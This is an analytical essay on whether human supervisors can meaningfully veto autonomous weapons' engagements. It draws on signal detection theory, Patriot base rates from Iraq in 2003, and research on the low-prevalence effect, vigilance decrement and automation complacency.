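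*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which Jacqueline Viteznik wrote for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines arguments from both camps. Viteznik argues that choices made before a weapon reaches the field largely fix the conditions for oversight, including what data to train it on, which failures to look for and what settings to test it in. She therefore recommends that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document for each system that lists its known failures and the uses for which it is unfit.

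But Viteznik would also guarantee the operator at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must respond sooner. That exemption would probably cover air defence batteries, and much of Viteznik's evidence that supervision fails comes from accidents with those batteries.

### How the two camps answer each other

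One weakness of certification is that nobody can test a weapon in every setting it will meet. Bode and Watts point out that a complex system can interact with its surroundings in too many ways to test them all. Cummings concedes that engineers cannot yet predict when a vision system will misidentify something. Viteznik gives the example of Maven, Pentagon software that picks out objects in surveillance imagery. It had learned from images of the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local ones. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that a review before deployment means little for a weapon that keeps learning in use.

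It is also difficult to run enough trials to show that a classifier rarely makes mistakes. If it makes no misidentifications in n independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has an incentive to create different ones.

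The certification camp can object that the stricter supervision Bode and Watts want demands attention nobody can give. Bode and Watts want operators who can scrutinise the machine's decisions, yet Hawley, on whom they rely heavily, thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Heller expects it to get harder as combat speeds up and one person has to follow a swarm of weapons. A law that required close supervision might then give operators more duties without making them any better able to carry them out.

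Bode and Watts can reply that their conditions rule out weapons that nobody can supervise properly. Heller answers them directly, arguing that such a limit makes sense only if weapons without meaningful control cause unnecessary deaths, and he expects them to reduce such deaths. Testing that forecast would require knowing the error rates of the weapon alone, of the weapon with a supervisor, and of the forces that would otherwise do the fighting.

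### The reply from those who want a human decision

Advocates of human control can accept much of this criticism. If a crew can't keep up with a weapon, they can propose slowing it down or narrowing its use instead of removing the crew. They also don't have to rely on the operator alone. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the chair of the Geneva expert group called in April 2026 for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph of the draft text that included oversight by a "responsible chain of command". The advocates' position is already close to the life-cycle view, except that they want binding rules.

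They can also say that testing and supervision aren't alternatives, because a supervisor may be the only remaining check when a certified weapon meets a situation its testers didn't foresee. The quality of certification also depends on the government that runs it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed a requirement concerning operators' judgment. The group campaigns against these weapons, but it makes a fair point that a military in a hurry to field a weapon has reason to set an easy test.

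Some advocates object on moral grounds, as Sparrow does. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who held that a human should decide afresh each time, even if a machine "may be more accurate than humans". Heller answers that a weapon only carries out rules that people have written, so a human has decided to kill. But Heyns was asking for a decision about the person who is there now, which is different from deciding months earlier to attack a class of targets.

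The disagreement about safety is easier to test. It depends on five questions of fact:

1. How rare are misidentifications among the engagements that reach the supervisor? A low base rate helps the case for certification, but it may also make the remaining errors harder to catch.
2. Can people stay alert through a long watch in which almost nothing goes wrong? If they can't, requiring a decision on each attack will add less safety than its advocates hope.
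3. Does the supervisor have evidence that the machine lacks? Without it, even an attentive supervisor may repeat the machine's mistakes.
4. How much can the supervisor check before the deadline? A guaranteed five seconds helps only if some useful check fits into it.
5. Do better displays, training and procedures raise d′, or do they mostly change how readily people veto? Bode and Watts need at least some improvement in d′, while Davidovic's argument suggests that engineers may get more agreement instead.

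## What happens when the machine is seldom wrong

A machine that rarely misidentifies a target gives its supervisor fewer errors to find, but it also means the supervisor should demand more evidence before using the veto. An ideal supervisor never tires, knows how often the machine is wrong and makes the best possible use of the evidence. When errors are rare enough, even this supervisor should let most of them through.

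### How much evidence should trigger a veto

Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of the engagements it proposes. Before the supervisor looks at a track, the odds that the machine has misidentified it are 1 to 99. The supervisor then notices that the track follows an airliner's route. Say this is true of 30% of wrong engagements and 1% of right ones. The clue is then 30 times as common when the machine is wrong. Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 30 to 99. The chance of an error has risen from 1% to 23%, but the machine is still probably right.

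Whether 23% justifies a veto depends on what each mistake would cost. A veto is worthwhile if the chance that the machine is wrong, times the cost of a wrong strike, exceeds the chance that it is right, times the cost of a false veto. With p for the base rate, this means vetoing whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false veto / cost of a wrong strike]

If a wrong strike and a false veto are equally bad, β is 99, and the airliner's route isn't enough evidence to stop the attack. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad, β is about 5, and the supervisor should stop the attack.

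To find the matching point on the evidence axis, put the peak of the curve for right engagements at zero and the peak for wrong ones at d′. At any point x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the second curve divided by the height of the first, which works out to e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

x = ln β / d′ + d′ / 2

The ideal value of c, the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the peaks at d′/2, is ln β / d′. Rare errors make β large, which moves the criterion to the right, and it moves further when d′ is small. A supervisor with poor evidence should therefore defer more to a machine that is seldom wrong.

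The table applies the rule to 1,000 proposed engagements, of which 10 are wrong and 990 right. The last two rows show the results if the supervisor has orders to catch 95% of the errors regardless of the consequences.

| How the supervisor sets the criterion | d′ | Errors caught (of 10) | Right engagements stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally costly | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong strike 20 times as costly | 2 | 5.8 | 36 |
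| Wrong strike 20 times as costly | 3 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Must catch 95% | 2 | 9.5 | 358 |
| Must catch 95% | 3 | 9.5 | 87 |

The supervisor in the top row makes the best possible decisions and still misses nine out of ten errors. A low hit rate is therefore not enough to show automation bias or complacency. It has to be compared with that of an ideal supervisor who has the same evidence and weighs wrong strikes against false vetoes in the same way. For a supervisor with a d′ of 2, catching 95% of errors is the right policy only if a wrong strike is about 360 times as bad as a false veto.

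That ratio is plausible for some attacks, and a veto is worth much more when the target can wait. If a drone operator stops a strike on a parked lorry, someone usually has to look again, and the lorry may drive off. In air defence, a false veto can be the worse mistake. If letting a missile through would do ten times as much harm as shooting down a friendly jet, an ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2 would catch fewer than one error in a hundred at this base rate.

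### What a better machine does to the veto

The next table shows what happens as the machine makes fewer errors, with d′ held at 2 and a wrong strike still counted as being as bad as 20 false vetoes. Each row describes 10,000 proposed engagements.

| Base rate | Misidentifications | Share caught | Errors that get through | Right engagements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 92% | 81 | 2,466 |
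| 1% | 100 | 58% | 42 | 356 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 17% | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.2 |

As the machine improves, the share of errors that the supervisor catches falls from 92% to 2%, but the number that get through also falls, from 81 to about one. Ranking these systems by the supervisor's hit rate would therefore put them in reverse order of safety. The rate of uncaught errors, p × (1 − hit rate), is the measure that matters to the people under the missiles.

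With these costs, the rate of uncaught errors peaks when the machine is wrong about 9% of the time. When it is wrong half the time, only 31 errors per 10,000 engagements go uncaught, because the ideal supervisor distrusts it enough to veto about 70% of the correct engagements too. Below 9%, improving the machine reduces uncaught errors even though the supervisor catches a smaller share of all errors.

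The table supports part of the case for certification. The supervisor prevents 919 wrong strikes in the top row but only 0.02 in the bottom row. If testing could show that a weapon belonged in the bottom row, a veto would add almost nothing, and engineers would do better to keep improving the classifier. But this argument holds only if the base rate is low where the weapon is used.

### When a veto does more harm than good

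A supervisor who vetoes too readily can make matters worse. The veto does more good than harm when

p × hit rate × cost of a wrong strike > (1 − p) × false veto rate × cost of a false veto

Rearranging this gives hit rate / false veto rate > β, with the same β as before. The ideal supervisor always passes, because each veto rests on evidence with a likelihood ratio above β. (The inequality leaves out the crew's wages and any harm from the delay while a weapon waits for consent.)

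A real supervisor may do more harm than good when the machine is seldom wrong. The supervisor with a hit rate of 84% and a false veto rate of 16% has a ratio of about 5.3. If the base rate of error is 1% and a wrong strike is 20 times as harmful as a false veto, β is 4.95, so the supervisor helps slightly. In 1,000 engagements, this supervisor prevents harm equivalent to 168 false vetoes and makes 157 false vetoes. If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the supervisor's ability and habits stay the same, the supervisor prevents harm equivalent to only 17 false vetoes and makes 159.

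A supervisor should become more reluctant to veto as the machine gets better, and a rule that set the same minimum hit rate for all weapons would do harm with the best ones. But it is hard to judge how reluctant to be, because the supervisor has to know the base rate of errors, which can change suddenly when a weapon moves to a different battlefield.

### The base rate in Iraq in 2003

Armed forces publish little data for calculating a base rate, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq is an exception. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft.

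Two losses in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%. Two wrong engagements out of 11, a fraction Hawley also gives, is 18%, which is more than 3,000 times as high. A pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery would want the rate per sortie. Measured per engagement, the Patriot was often wrong, and this is the rate the supervisor needs, because nearly all of the 41,000 flights never came up for a veto.

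The 18% is a rough estimate. With only 11 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and even that assumes the cases were independent. The count also covers completed engagements, whereas the base rate concerns proposed ones, and nobody has published how many proposals the crews turned down. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriots also targeted a third friendly aircraft, and that crews did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were predicted to land. Adding the third aircraft raises the figure to 25%. Adding the six missiles instead, as correct identifications, lowers it to 12%. All three estimates are far above the 1% in the worked example.

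The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, attributed the losses partly to the number of opportunities for error. With 41,000 flights and 60 Patriot fire units, it reasoned, there were millions of possible observations of a friendly aircraft by a battery, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 2.5 million observations, and a failure rate of one in a million would then produce two or three accidents. But 2.5 million is an upper limit, because it assumes that every battery observed every flight, and the batteries were spread across eight countries.

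The low rate of losses per flight also doesn't mean that identification failures were rare. The same report found that the Mode IV IFF system, one of the main protections, performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Losses were presumably rare because few friendly aircraft also looked like missiles to the software.

The report also gives a ratio of about 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, which is a more useful figure for the supervisor. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate per flight can make a large share of engagements wrong. To bring the base rate of wrong engagements down to 1%, the Patriot would have had to misidentify only one friendly flight in about 450,000, making it about 22 times as reliable as it was.

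The enemy can also change the base rate of errors. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, the same two misidentifications would have made up 0.2% of the engagements. An ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2, who considered stopping a correct engagement as bad as allowing a wrong one, would catch about 60% of the errors at a base rate of 18% and about 2% at 0.2%. The Defense Science Board described crews trained to trust the software and follow largely automatic procedures, which suited a heavy missile attack, but who then fought in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. For the conditions of 2003, the model supports that recommendation, provided that the operators had some useful evidence of their own.

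### How people respond to rare targets

Real supervisors become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, even though they don't calculate β. Psychologists have measured this many times and call it the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

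Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with students who looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Ten of the students worked under the usual rules, and their results show what changed:

| Displays with a target | Missed | False alarms | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
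| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The last two columns apply the formulas for d′ and c to the group averages. The students could tell tools from other objects equally well throughout, and they missed more tools because they demanded more evidence before reporting one. An ideal observer with the same d′ and constant penalties for each kind of error would have moved the criterion by about 1.0 between the top and bottom rows, and the students moved it by about 0.8. Much of what looks like human failure in these experiments is therefore close to what the theory recommends. It is a failure when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and people don't allow for that.

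Larger bodies of evidence also indicate that the criterion moves. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the criterion changed with prevalence but d′ did not, and that people also gave up searching sooner when targets were rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations more conservative at low prevalence (these are standard deviations across participants, not units of c). The average difference in sensitivity was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because some weak results went unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues doubt that missing studies could overturn so large an effect.

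The sensitivity result relies on d′, which assumes that the two curves are equally wide, and X-ray searches appear to violate that assumption. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, recommends dₐ instead, which allows the curve for targets to be wider. Several X-ray studies suggest that the target curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the curve for harmless bags. In that case, the usual formula for d′ overestimates the sensitivity of cautious observers, so a constant d′ can hide a real decline. If that width also applied to Fleck and Mitroff's students, their sensitivity would have fallen from about 3.3 to 3.0 as targets became rarer. The change in criterion would still account for most of the extra misses.

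### Why people miss them

Some misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff gave ten other students a key for reversing their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 27% of the rarest targets, about the same as the students without the key. After corrections, they missed 10%, the same as at medium prevalence. They had often noticed the target just after pressing the button for "no target". However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often miss some kinds of rare target when they can correct themselves. A Patriot operator also has a short time to reverse an approval, because the missile can be aborted in flight, according to Hawley, but many weapons don't allow this.

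Inattention may also explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People searching for rare targets did especially badly when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained the misses so well that prevalence added little. Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause, because some of the competing models were nearly as good and two decades of research also point to a direct effect of prevalence.

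If this explanation is right, a supervisor has a worse problem than a cautious criterion. Mind wandering increased false alarms as well as misses, which indicates a loss of sensitivity. Ordering the supervisor to veto more readily can't restore attention, even if it corrects the criterion.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the criterion moved further, by about one standard deviation, in studies that gave people feedback after every trial on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In a few recent experiments, on road hazards and on diseased blood cells, people became more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. But Fleck and Mitroff found the prevalence effect without giving any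 feedback, as did Dewis and colleagues.

It is hard to say which of these patterns a supervisor would follow. In a simulator, supervisors can get feedback on every decision, and a few weeks of being told that the machine was right would train them not to use the veto. In war, a supervisor who stops an engagement may never learn what the target was. The job also partly resembles both kinds of experiment, because the supervisor searches a screen for anything suspicious and then classifies one track at a time as correctly or wrongly labelled.

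### Professionals and very rare targets

Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary. The radiologists may have been more careful in the later session for other reasons, such as knowing it was a study. But Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier experiment in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy, and they suggest that people who spend 30 seconds or more on each image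 are less prone to hasty answers.

Professional airport screeners showed the usual effect in Buser's research. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far the criterion moved. Staffing batteries with more expert crews, as some propose, may raise d′, but there is little reason to think that it would stop the criterion from moving when errors are rare.

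Most experiments use targets that appear in 2% to 5% of trials. Few go below 1%, though a certified weapon's error rate ought to be that low. The best evidence for such rare targets comes from a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed bags. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of its trials and found that detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. However, the stakes in a game are low, and the rare items may have been harder to see for reasons other than their rarity.

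These frequencies are for particular forbidden items, not for all of them combined. The same distinction applies to weapons, which can misidentify targets in several ways. A battery may mistake a jet for a ballistic missile or for a missile that homes on radar, or it may create a track out of electronic interference. Even if 1% of engagements are wrong, each kind of error may occur in only 0.1%, and a supervisor who has learned to spot one kind may not notice another. Similarly, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that the benefit of planting known targets depended on how often they matched the target in question.

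### From search experiments to a missile battery

The low prevalence effect has turned up in many settings, including some that resemble a radar screen more than a still picture of a suitcase does. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list mammograms, skin lesions, baggage, driving hazards and moving displays. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who watched a changing display continuously, which is closer to what an air defence crew does. These people never finish one search and start the next, so giving up early can't be the main explanation. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found that people often missed rare hazards when they glimpsed a road scene only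 briefly. In *No stone unturned*, people who rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, even though they searched for just as long.

The effect is therefore a reasonable forecast for supervisors of weapons, but only a forecast, because the tasks differ. In these experiments, participants looked for an object in a picture. A supervisor looks for a mistake in a judgment that a machine has already made and displayed, often without a picture. Seeing the machine's label could make crews more reluctant to veto. They could also become less reluctant if the memory of a recent accident leads them to overestimate the base rate of errors.

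An experiment could settle much of this. Trained crews would supervise a simulated battery whose software was wrong in 20%, 2% or 0.2% of the engagements it proposed. The researchers would tell the crews how bad each kind of mistake was, withhold feedback from half of them, and collect confidence ratings to trace the whole ROC curve. They could then compare each crew's hit rate with that of an ideal supervisor with the same sensitivity. If crews came close to the ideal, telling them to be more careful would achieve little, and only better evidence would help. If they fell well short because their criterion was too strict, better instructions might help. A fall in sensitivity at low base rates would be the most damaging result for the veto, because improving the software would then make supervisors miss a larger share of its errors than the lower base rate alone would cause.

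The experiment would be large but feasible. Estimating a hit rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 misidentifications. At a base rate of 0.2%, that means 48,000 proposed engagements, or 400 hours at 30 seconds each. Fifty operators could do this in one eight-hour day each, but misses cluster within individuals, so a careful design would need more people.

To measure the base rate, armed forces would have to log every engagement that a weapon proposes, including the ones that crews veto, and establish afterwards what each target was. No laboratory can supply this figure. It is easiest to collect in exercises, because the organisers know the identity of every aircraft. Boese reported that the Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000, and that it made simulated engagements of friendly forces again in an exercise in April 2002. The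 spokesperson who confirmed those errors did not say how many correct engagements the system had also proposed, so the errors do not give a base rate.

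## Whether attention lasts through a long watch

People notice fewer signals as a watch goes on, whereas an ideal supervisor would be as alert at the end as at the start. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They began to study it because of a failure in the Second World War, when British airmen searching by radar for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched their screens. The airmen were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

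### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank white dial. A pointer moved round it one step each second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, so 1% of the movements were signals. Accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, cites an estimate that the decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

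Mackworth also looked for ways to keep people alert. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. One group waited for a telephone message while watching the clock. After an hour, a message encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Mackworth told another group to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone, but they did no better then. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the telephone call's effect to the interruption and note that urging people to be especially attentive did not help. A missile crew may therefore lose detections even when it knows an attack is likely.

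### Sensitivity or criterion

Mackworth counted missed signals, so we can't tell from his results whether people became less able to see the skips or less willing to report them. In 1963, two pairs of researchers used signal detection theory to find out. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d′ held steady, but Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d′ fell.

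Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile them. He argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and people must compare each event with a standard held in memory. In his 1979 experiment, four groups listened to sounds for 45 minutes. Sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group that had to notice a slightly louder tone among tones that came every two seconds. The criterion appeared to become stricter in all four groups.

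In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. They found that sensitivity fell in most conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no fall. The table gives their averages, as Klein and Feltmate report them. In a "simultaneous" task, everything needed for the judgment is in front of the observer, whereas a "successive" task requires a comparison with memory.

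| Task | Event rate | What people judged | Conditions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Physical feature | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbol or number | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Physical feature | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbol or number | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Physical feature | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbol or number | 3 | 0.78 |
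| Successive | High | Physical feature | 45 | 0.72 |
| Successive | High | Symbol or number | 5 | 0.76 |

The effect size is the fall in sensitivity from the first part of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of random variation in the scores, so the overall average of 0.71 doesn't mean that d′ fell by 0.71. An older estimate of the loss is easier to use. John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and estimated that d′ fell by about 20% where the fall was statistically significant. A fall of that size would cut the hit rate from 84% to 73% for a supervisor with a d′ of 2 who keeps the false veto rate at 16%.

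A supervisor who waits for a battery to propose engagements judges symbols and numbers that arrive slowly. Only four of the 138 conditions in the meta-analysis combined those features, and their results were inconsistent. The meta-analysis is good evidence that sensitivity scores often fall during a watch, but it isn't enough to predict whether this supervisor's would.

### A statistical artefact

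In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many of these apparent losses of sensitivity were really shifts in the criterion. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but people in vigilance experiments make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall. If hits drop while false alarms stay near zero, the calculated d′ falls even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

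Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 3 throughout, and c rises from 1 to 1.5 during the watch. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the false alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. With 100 harmless events in each part of the watch, the observer has about an even chance of making no false alarms in either part. A researcher who then applies the usual correction, which counts zero false alarms as half of one, would record a false alarm rate of 0.5% for both parts. The measured d′ would fall from 3.1 to 2.6, even though the observer's ability to tell signals from noise had not changed.

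Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to spot the names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words. For one group, they included names of other creatures as lures to tempt people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed every word, but when they compared only the targets with the lures, the fall disappeared and the shift in the criterion remained.

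Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had misinterpreted earlier research and relied on an unconventional task. Klein and Feltmate agree that the critique ignored much of the literature. They accept that sensitivity can appear to fall when the false alarm rate is too low to drop further, but they think this doesn't justify rejecting losses of sensitivity in every vigilance task. The older experiments need repeating with methods that avoid this artefact.

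### Lapses

A person who is thinking about something else doesn't weigh the evidence, so neither the criterion nor d′ describes the failure. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, distinguished such lapses from changes in criterion and sensitivity by varying the strength of the signal. A psychometric curve plots how often people report a signal against its strength. If the criterion becomes stricter, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep. If people lapse, the top of the curve drops because they miss even obvious signals.

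McCarley and Yamani compared the performance of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity in the last block. Later studies support the first two findings more than the third. Gyles and colleagues (2023) tested people online and found the changes listed in their title, *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary on McCarley and Yamani's paper, reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task. An earlier analysis of those data had found a loss of sensitivity, but the psychometric curves pointed to lapses instead.

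The strongest evidence against a loss of sensitivity comes from *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a study of 356 people who judged the distance between two small marks. The experimenters added moving visual noise and showed 40 pairs a minute, which was meant to bring out any loss of sensitivity. Participants adopted a stricter criterion and lapsed more often, but there was decisive evidence against a fall in sensitivity. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (May 2026), Skinner, Cook and colleagues also found a change in the criterion rather than in d′.

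### Too much work or too little

Researchers also disagree about why people's attention fails. According to the overload account, known as resource theory, attention is a limited supply that a demanding task uses up faster than the brain restores it. Grier and colleagues (2003) note that people rate vigilance tasks as hard work on a standard workload questionnaire, although the tasks look undemanding. Faster events usually make the decrement worse, which also fits this account. According to the underload account, the task is too monotonous to hold people's attention, and their minds drift. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* linked the decrement to thoughts unrelated to the task in two studies with 730 participants.

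*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* is evidence against at least the simple form of the overload account, because running out of attention should have reduced sensitivity in such a demanding task. High workload ratings don't show which account is right, since it may take effort to keep watching something boring. For a weapon's crew, overload suggests giving the supervisor less to watch, while underload suggests giving the supervisor more to do.

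A third account, expectancy, explains the stricter criterion without any failure of attention. People may start a session expecting too many signals and become more cautious about reporting them as they learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports this as a major cause. Part of the decrement would then be the prevalence effect developing during the watch, and this shift could bring the supervisor closer to the ideal criterion.

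### Why lapses limit the veto

Orders and incentives can correct a criterion that has become too strict. See's review reports that people detect more signals when the payoffs favour reporting them.

Lapses in attention limit how high the hit rate can go. Suppose the supervisor with a hit rate of 84% and a false veto rate of 16% now approves one engagement in five without thinking. The rates fall to 67% and 13%. A researcher who didn't know about the lapses would calculate a d′ of 1.6 instead of 2 and a slightly stricter criterion, and might conclude that the supervisor's judgment had deteriorated, even though it is as good as before in the other four engagements.

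Changing the criterion cannot raise this supervisor's hit rate above 80%, and even reaching 78% would mean stopping about 39% of correct engagements. Threatening to punish misses might make lapses less frequent, but a supervisor who is thinking about something else can't respond to the threat. Breaks are more promising, given Mackworth's result. Requiring the supervisor's consent for each engagement helps only if a distracted supervisor does nothing instead of approving out of habit.

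### Watching a machine that seldom fails

People taking the clock test look for the signal themselves, whereas a weapon's supervisor often has other work and watches software that does most of the detecting. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this arrangement with 40 people who used a simple flight simulator. In one experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges for faults, and they had to step in when the software missed one.

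*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail. The 24 participants each completed four half-hour sessions, with 16 faults in every ten minutes. For some participants, the software always caught 14 of the 16, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes.

People whose software alternated in reliability soon found more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software had constant reliability found far fewer, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. When the software failed completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up. The researchers called the effect complacency. A thoroughly tested weapon in a stable setting would resemble the constant software, so the consistency that certifiers look for may make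 its supervisor less likely to catch a failure.

It made no significant difference whether the constant software caught 14 faults or nine, even though catching nine left people more than three times as many to find. That seems to contradict the prevalence effect, but with about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

Calling these people "complacent" may also be unfair. The experimenters had told them to focus on steering and fuel because the software would handle the gauges, although they also had to supervise the software. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. Missed failures may therefore reflect a reasonable decision about where to look. If so, taking other duties away from the supervisor would help, but it would also make the job duller and leave more time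 for the mind to wander.

Software that misses one fault in eight is also much less reliable than a certified weapon should be. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman examined a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once in a session. More people missed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. With one failure per person, such an experiment can estimate how many people miss it but not an individual's d′. Experience alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

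### Crews on real watches

Laboratory volunteers look for trivial signals and lose nothing if they miss one, whereas a battery's crew has training and comrades, and may be under missile attack. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) cites evidence that danger and training both matter. People threatened with an electric shock did better on a vigilance task than people who weren't, and newly trained operators' performance declined much more during the task than experienced operators' did. But people first noticed the problem in wartime crews under threat, so danger and training evidently don't eliminate it.

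Modern displays may help more. Mackworth's signals were faint and brief, like the blips on wartime radar, and See notes that such signals are now rare. The National Academies chapter describes experiments with complex displays, in which any of 6 to 36 sources could produce a signal. Performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though people missed many signals from the start. A supervisor watching a dozen tracks might therefore have a steady but low hit rate.

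The field study closest to air defence comes from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches North American airspace. In *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, Pigeau and colleagues (1995) added simulated aircraft to the live picture that operators in Ontario were monitoring and measured how quickly the operators noticed them. The simulated tracks looked exactly like real ones. The researchers found no overall slowing during a shift, but detection clearly slowed between midnight and seven in the morning. The effect was weaker than in laboratory studies. Slower detection matters because, for a supervisor with only seconds to act, it can be as bad as a miss. However, these operators were finding new aircraft, not checking a machine's labels.

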